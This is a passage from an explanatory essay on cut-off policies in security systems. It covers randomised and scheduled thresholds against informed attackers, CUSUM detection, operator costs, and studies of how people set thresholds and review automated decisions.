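Lisý and colleagues use this example to prove that the exact optimum can require infinitely many cut-offs, but in practice a few can be enough. If the defender could use only the cut-offs 0 and 0.5, it would choose 0 with probability 0.6, and the expected cost would be 0.80. This achieves about nine tenths of the possible saving. More generally, Lisý and colleagues show that the loss from using a limited set of cut-offs is small if the defender's costs change little between neighbouring cut-offs.

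Other work also finds a role for randomisation:

- *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012) models a defender who counts attacks on a file server and uses a threshold to separate spies from spammers. The spy chooses how often to attack.
- *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, under its assumptions about the attacker, a random mixture of two classifiers can have a lower worst-case risk than a single classifier.
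- *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) finds an equilibrium defence that amounts to a random choice among threshold classifiers.

In that model, the defender loses nothing by considering only a family of classifiers that is as simple, by a standard measure of complexity, as a single adjustable cut-off. The learner has to find a distribution over cut-offs instead of one number, but it doesn't need an unrestricted policy. However, the cut-offs apply to a function derived from the analysis of the game, which may not be the trust score the organisation already has.

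### Fixed cut-offs chosen with the attacker in mind

Defenders who can't randomise can still choose fixed cut-offs on the assumption that the attacker will know them. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, do this for several computers with separate detectors. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should not rely on keeping its design secret. In their model, the attacker knows the probability that each detector will miss him and attacks the set of computers that gives the highest expected damage.

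At the best settings, every computer belongs to at least one of the attacker's equally good targets. If a computer did not, the defender could make that computer's detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms without attracting an attack. The right cut-off for one computer therefore depends on the cut-offs of all the others.

Laszka and colleagues tested this with a detector trained on a public dataset of program activity. Using the same cut-off everywhere, rather than setting the cut-offs jointly, increased the defender's loss by at least 8 per cent in an example with three computers and at least 18 per cent in a model of a water network with 18 sensors. Finding the attacker's best set of targets is computationally hard in general, so for the water network they assumed an attacker who adds one target at a time. In tests with up to ten sensors, this simpler attacker did as well as the best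 possible one in at least 94.9 per cent of cases.

The two papers differ in what an attacker can learn from the cut-off. In the model of Lisý and colleagues, he learns exactly how strong an attack can be without triggering an inspection. In the model of Laszka and colleagues, he learns only the probability that the detector will miss him. The detector's noise already leaves him partly uncertain about being caught, as a random cut-off would. Randomising is therefore likely to help most where attackers can control their score precisely, for example because they can test attacks on their own copy of the detector.

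The defender can also change the cut-off on a fixed timetable. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) consider systems in which an attack does more harm at some times than at others. The attacker knows the timetable and chooses when to begin the attack.

Suppose an undetected attack does damage of 5 per hour during an eight-hour peak and 1 per hour otherwise. A sensitive setting detects it after one hour, and its false alarms add a loss of 0.5 per hour. A loose setting detects it after four hours, and its false alarms add 0.1 per hour. Over a day with the worst attack, the total loss is 12 + 5 = 17 with the sensitive setting and 2.4 + 20 = 22.4 with the loose one. Using the sensitive setting for nine hours and the loose one for the other fifteen reduces the loss to 4.5 + 1.5 + 5 = 11. The ninth hour is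 necessary because an attack could begin at the end of the peak. Switching is better than using the sensitive setting all day if the two daily changes add less than 6 to the loss.

In simulations of a water network, Ghafouri and colleagues found that such timetables did better than the best fixed threshold. In a later journal version, Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2019) reported a significant improvement over fixed thresholds that don't account for the changing conditions. Staff can read a timetable in advance, which they can't do with a random cut-off.

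### Evidence that adds up

One reply to all this is that knowing the cut-off helps an attacker much less if the defender accumulates evidence over time. Activity too weak to trigger an alarm in one step can still trigger one after many steps. The standard example is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. Ghafouri and colleagues give the rule as:

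S(k) = max(0, S(k − 1) + z(k))

Here z(k) is the evidence from step k, which is negative on average during normal operation, so the sum tends to stay near zero. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a system allows one unit of suspicious activity per step, so z is the number of units minus 1, and the threshold is 10. Ignoring random variation, steady activity of two units per step raises the sum by one each time and sets off an alarm at the eleventh step, after 22 units. Nobody can exceed 110 units in any 100 steps (the allowance of 100 plus the threshold of 10) without setting off an alarm. A rule that judges each step separately and allows up to five units per step would permit 500 units in the same period.

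CUSUM still uses one fixed, public cut-off, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the cut-off. But the method limits low-level activity without eliminating it. Activity that adds only one unit per step never raises the sum, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm it does over months. The defender could lower the allowance, but ordinary variation would then cause more false alarms. CUSUM also detects only attacks that shift the evidence on average, so it cannot detect one that leaves the alerts unchanged.

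An administrator who randomises the cut-off can also use the stricter one less often when an attack takes many steps. In the earlier example, suppose the administrator picks a new cut-off at random in each step, with a 10 per cent chance of picking the stricter one. The average cost of needless resets is then 1.3 per step instead of 4. An attacker who has to hold the account for 20 steps has only a 12 per cent chance of never facing the stricter cut-off.

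### What randomising costs operators

With a random cut-off, staff can no longer predict what the system will do with a given score. The number of resets also varies for reasons unrelated to attacks. If the administrator draws one cut-off a day for all accounts, a strict day produces four times as many needless resets as a loose one, so the help desk can't plan its work. Drawing a separate cut-off for each account evens out the workload but makes individual decisions harder to predict.

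Randomizing the cut-off also makes mistakes harder to investigate. To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs the cut-off that applied at the time, so the system has to record every draw and keep the record from attackers. After a successful attack on an account with the looser cut-off, investigators may find that the stricter one would have stopped it. The policy may still have been right, but that is hard to explain to the people affected.

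The administrator is also constantly tempted to abandon the policy. In the payoff table, the announced mixture keeps the attacker away, and every strict draw then seems to waste 3. Quietly dropping the strict cut-off saves money until attackers notice. Leaving the draws to software removes the daily temptation, although someone still has to resist changing the probabilities.

A system can randomise its cut-off and leave the score unchanged. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) separates what a system learns from the operational decisions it makes, and allows those decisions to be random. People can then still inspect the score, the possible cut-offs and their probabilities, but they can't know which cut-off will be drawn next.

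## Does a cut-off improve human oversight?

A cut-off makes it easier to predict, question and change what a security system does. Experiments with people suggest that a simple rule helps them anticipate a system's output, but do not suggest that it helps them notice when an individual decision is wrong.

### What a reviewer can do with a cut-off

Suppose a reviewer has to approve the rule "reset the account if its trust score is below 0.625". The reviewer can then:

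- predict the action, since an account with a score of 0.58 gets a reset and one with a score of 0.70 does not
- confirm that a less trusted account never gets a milder response than a more trusted one
- work out what the cut-off implies about the costs of the two possible errors
- test a change on past cases, because raising the cut-off to 0.70 affects only accounts with scores between the old value and the new one
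- make the change by editing one number, and know in advance that it makes the rule stricter at some scores and more lenient at none

None of this is easy with a neural policy that reads raw alerts. To check the order of the responses, the reviewer would first have to decide, for any two alert records, which deserves less trust. Retraining the network to be stricter could change its decision on any record.

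A test on logged past cases can show the effect of a new cut-off on an account only up to the first decision the cut-off would change, because a reset affects what happens to the account afterwards.

Part of the improvement in oversight comes from the trust score, not the cut-off. If a neural network takes the trust score as its only input, a reviewer can plot its decision at every score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and see whether the decision ever reverses as the score rises. The cut-off makes the plot unnecessary and gives the reviewer a single number to change.

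### The costs behind a cut-off

At the cut-off c, a reset and no action are equally good. Let S be the extra cost of leaving a compromised account alone instead of resetting it, and W the cost of resetting a legitimate one. Then (1 − c) × S = c × W, which gives:

S / W = c / (1 − c)

For the one-decision cut-off of 0.625, the ratio is 0.625 / 0.375, or 5/3, so a missed compromise counts as 5/3 times as bad as a needless reset. This matches the account example, where S is 5 and W is 3. Comparing the full loss of 15 with 3 would give the wrong ratio, because 10 of the 15 is lost even if the administrator resets the account.

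| Cut-off on trust | Implied cost of a missed compromise, in needless resets |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.625 | 1.7 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

A small change in the cut-off affects the implied ratio much more near the top of the scale than near the middle. Moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.54 raises the ratio from 1 to about 1.2, while moving it from 0.95 to 0.99 raises it from 19 to 99.

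Converting a cut-off into a ratio of harms also gives people something concrete to argue about. Roy and colleagues' design for military networks uses cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.85. If its scores were probabilities, these would imply that wrongly granting a request is 2.3 times as bad as wrongly refusing one in the less sensitive zone, and 5.7 times as bad in the more sensitive zone. A commander may well have a view on whether those ratios are high enough, but probably wouldn't have one on the cut-offs themselves.

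When decisions repeat, reviewers need to interpret the ratio more carefully. The long-run cut-off of 0.772 implies a ratio of 3.4, although the immediate harms are still 5 and 3. For an account at this cut-off, a missed compromise adds 11.8 to the long-run harm, and a needless reset adds 3.5. A reviewer who took 3.4 for the ratio of immediate harms would think that the organisation gives compromise twice as much weight, relative to needless resets, as it does. The reviewer can't tell from the cut-off alone how much of its strictness comes from the harm of an attack and how much from a forecast of future attacks.

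### What "explainable" means in the zero-trust papers

Ge and Zhu call their trust-threshold policy explainable and argue that explainability helps people understand a policy, trust its results and adopt the technology. The 2023 paper by Ge and colleagues repeats the claim and offers simulations as evidence.

In the simulations, the learned cut-off rises with the system's vulnerability and the attacker's stealth. Ge and colleagues point out that this matches common sense, since a defender should demand more trust when attacks are more likely to succeed.

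Checking how the cut-off changes as attackers grow stronger is a useful test of the algorithm, because a cut-off that fell would suggest a mistake. But no operators took part in the study, so it can't show that anyone understands or supervises the policy better. A neural policy could also pass a similar test by resetting more accounts as the systems became more vulnerable.

### People who set thresholds

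A cut-off is easy to change but harder to change well. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to inspect simulated products. A red or green signal showed whether a measurement had exceeded a threshold that the student had set and could change after every ten products. The student then decided whether to produce or discard the item. Either 15 or 85 per cent of the products were faulty. In some batches students lost 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, and in others these penalties were reversed.

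When false alarms became the worse error, the students should have required evidence 5.8 times as strong before the signal turned red, but on average they required evidence only 1.6 times as strong. Practice did not correct this.

The researchers also varied what the students saw while choosing. Students who saw the probability that a red or green signal would be correct (its predictive value) lost an average of 8.7 points per product. Those who saw the detection and false alarm rates lost 9.9 points, and those who saw neither lost 11.8. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant. A second experiment with 57 students produced the same ranking.

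Predictive values helped the students adjust to the share of faulty products, but not to the costs of errors. Students commonly reported aiming for about 95 per cent certainty on one kind of signal and about 85 per cent on the other, a strategy that ignores what each error costs.

The students set their threshold on a raw measurement, so the best setting depended on how common faults were. If they had set it on the probability of a fault, the best threshold would have been 0.29 when misses cost more and 0.71 when false alarms did, whatever the share of faulty products. A calibrated trust score therefore already accounts for the base rate, but the administrator must still adjust for costs, which the students did badly with every display. It would probably be better to ask administrators for the costs and compute the cut-off than to give them a slider, though Botzer and colleagues did not test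 this.

They also describe a 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, in which about 30 per cent of people's threshold adjustments went in the wrong direction, but these people still performed nearly as well as those whose system set the best threshold automatically. This may be because small errors near the optimum make little difference. In the account example, a cut-off of 0.60 instead of 0.625 loses at most 0.2 in a single decision. Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to performance. In a 2002 study of forecasting software that Botzer and colleagues cite, users were happier when they could adjust the system, but their forecasts were no better overall because some chose worse models.

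In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) analyse when users could get such settings right. They are pessimistic because users find it difficult to collect the information they need and to determine the correct setting, especially since they react strongly to false alarms.

Both obstacles seem worse in security than in a factory. The owner of a needlessly reset account complains the same day, while a missed compromise may never be discovered, so an administrator who responds to complaints will tend to set the cut-off too low. Learning from outcomes is also slow. Suppose an administrator tests a stricter rule by resetting accounts with a trust score of 0.66. Counting only immediate effects, each reset gains 5 or loses 3, and the average is a loss of 0.28. The administrator would need to find out whether each of about 730 such accounts was compromised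 before the average loss was two standard errors from zero.

### People who check individual decisions

Supervisors also have to catch a system's mistakes case by case, and transparency can make this harder. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first experiment, the model had either two inputs or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its output. The predictions were the same in every group for nearly all the apartments.

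People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model, although following the model would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, which used lower prices, had the same result.

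In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, but not when people were warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra numbers distracting people from the apartment itself.

A cut-off is much shorter than a regression formula, so it may distract people less. It could still draw an analyst's attention to the gap between 0.58 and 0.625 and away from something odd about the account. The experiments suggest asking analysts for their own judgement before showing them the score, and flagging unusual accounts. The participants were members of the public estimating prices, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to security analysts.

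The formula did help the researchers, who could see how heavily the model weighted bathrooms and so knew which apartments it would get wrong. Transparency may be more useful to someone with time to study a rule than to someone working through a queue.

There is also some evidence from security professionals. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The 167 analysts each judged 25 emails, and one group saw the agent's verdicts with short explanations. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced errors by swapping verdicts and explanations.

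When the agent wrongly called a malicious email safe, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17 per cent of those working without the agent. When it wrongly called a safe email malicious, there was no significant difference between the two groups. Correct verdicts helped. Analysts who saw the verdicts cleared 86 per cent of the safe emails that the agent had called safe, compared with 65 per cent for those who did not.

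Of every 20 emails that the agent called safe in the trial, 19 were safe. Showing people the agent's verdicts on these 20 emails would prevent about four needless flags and add 0.29 missed attacks. The verdicts therefore do more harm than good on these emails only if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a needless flag. By comparison, the trial's scoring gave four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a safe one.

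Bono concludes that having analysts review emails the agent labels safe has little benefit, and Microsoft's product closes them automatically. I think this is too strong as a general rule, since analysts who saw a wrong "safe" verdict still caught 54 per cent of those attacks, and automatic closing would catch none. Whether this justifies the analysts' time depends on the costs and on how often the agent errs. It also matters that Microsoft was testing its own product and that each analyst saw only one artificial error of each kind.

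Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of presenting an AI's recommendation to 12 analysts and 12 students:

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
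| Confidence, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The confidence display resembles a bare trust score, and it led to the fewest correct decisions. The third display is the closest to experimenting with a cut-off, because participants could sometimes move sliders and watch the decision boundary shift. It improved accuracy but took the most effort. Each percentage is based on only 96 decisions, and every group received recommendations, so the study can't show whether a confidence display is better than no recommendation. Rajhans, who works for a security vendor, describes the resulting guidelines as preliminary.

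Analysts may lack evidence about the case rather than an account of the rule. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers embedded in a security operations centre saw analysts repeatedly collect evidence from several systems, then decide using their knowledge of the organisation. The researchers built an AI companion that gathered the evidence and drafted reports but left the decision to the analysts. The researchers first relied on it for their own work, then offered it to experienced analysts for four months. A trust score with a published cut-off would not have supplied the evidence or the knowledge of the organisation.

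### An explanation of the last step

The main objection to calling a cut-off explainable is that it explains only the last step of the decision. An employee may learn that the system reset her account because its score was 0.58 and the cut-off is 0.625. If a neural network produced the score, she still doesn't know why it was 0.58, and a mistake is more likely in the score than in its comparison with the cut-off.

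A reviewer can check a score from Bayes' rule more easily than a classifier's score. In the account example, an alert multiplies the odds of compromise by nine, and a reviewer can challenge that figure with data on how often the detector fires on legitimate and compromised accounts. A classifier's score usually comes without such data.

Supporters of cut-offs can reply that the value judgement belongs in the last step. The score estimates how likely a compromise is, and the cut-off reflects how serious the organisation considers each kind of error. Technical staff can check the estimate against outcomes without agreeing on how bad a lockout is, and managers can debate the harm from each kind of error without understanding the classifier. A neural policy trained on rewards combines the risk estimate with the value judgement. If it resets too few accounts, a reviewer can't easily tell whether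 it underestimates the risk or gives too much weight to the disruption.

I find this reply convincing for a single decision with a calibrated score, but less so elsewhere. For the overconfident classifier in the discussion of learned scores, the best cut-off was 0.90, although the costs were still 5 and 3. Anyone who converted 0.90 into a cost ratio would get 9 instead of 5/3, because the cut-off was also compensating for bad estimates. With repeated decisions, the cut-off also reflects a forecast, as the figure of 0.772 shows. An organisation that wants to keep values and estimates apart should therefore record the costs and probabilities it used to compute the cut-off, as well as the cut-off itself.

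People who can read a rule may still not know whether it is right. Left unchecked, the written vetoes that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested would have blocked between 16 and 78 per cent of the requests that the access policies allowed. A different rule, often in another part of the policy, permitted most of the wrongly blocked requests, so a reader who compared a veto only with its source sentence could easily have approved it. The researchers found the errors by having a program test every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. The nearest equivalent for a cut-off is to test it on logged cases with known outcomes.

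### Trees, distilled policies and the price of a simple rule

Decision trees offer more flexibility than one cut-off while remaining readable. In *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*, Ciocan and Mišić (2022) learn rules for when to stop a process as a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one variable with a cut-off. Finding the best tree is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm builds one from the top down, adding questions that improve the average reward on sample histories. They tested it on deciding when to exercise financial options, and the trees yielded higher rewards than leading methods that do not produce readable rules.

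A threshold policy is a decision tree with one question, whether the score is below the cut-off. A second question, whether this is the last step, could handle an account that will close on a known date. The policy would then reset the account if its score is below 0.625 in the last step, or below about 0.77 in earlier steps. A reviewer can still predict every action, and at any given step a lower score never leads to a milder response.

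Larger trees can lose these advantages. In the earlier example with four bands in the wrong order, a tree could reset accounts in the first and third bands but not the second, which no single cut-off can do. The tree then resets some accounts while sparing less trusted ones, and a reader who treats the score as a probability can't explain that with any single cost ratio. A tree with five levels of questions can also have 32 endpoints, which is a lot to check by eye.

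Another approach, called distillation, is to train a neural network and then extract a readable policy from it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with an algorithm called VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the network and gives more weight to situations where the wrong action would do more harm. On versions of the video game Pong and a pole-balancing task, the trees performed as well as the networks. The researchers also proved properties of the trees, for example that one never loses a simplified version of Pong.

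The reviewer sees the actual rule if the organisation deploys the tree. If it instead deploys the network and keeps the tree as an explanation, the two may disagree. At 98 per cent agreement, a network that makes 10,000 decisions a day would differ from the tree about 200 times a day, and an attacker would have good reason to look for those cases.

Distillation could also show whether a cut-off is enough. Hammar and Stadler found a soft threshold in a network they had trained without one. If a distilled tree contains only one test, on the trust score, the organisation can replace the tree with a cut-off and lose little. If the tree repeatedly tests something else, such as the time since the last reset, the score is probably missing information.

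"The Price of Interpretability" (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2019) uses its title as a term for the predictive accuracy lost by making a model easier to understand. This loss can be close to zero, as in the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, where the two-input model was almost as accurate as the eight-input one. For policies, the corresponding measure is the extra loss from using the best simple rule instead of the best rule of any kind. It is zero where the threshold theorems apply, and a quarter of the possible gain in the four-band example.

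In published comparisons, simple policies sometimes seem to perform better than the alternatives, as when Ciocan and Mišić's trees beat more complex methods, or when cut-offs beat the general learner PPO at recovering servers. In these cases the more flexible method failed to find the best policy available to it, because the set of all policies includes the simple ones. An operator who can't compute the optimum can still train a network and a cut-off on the same simulator. If the network does clearly better than the best cut-off, the difference is a lower limit on the performance lost by using a cut-off instead of the optimal policy. If it does not, the loss may be small, or the network may have trained badly.
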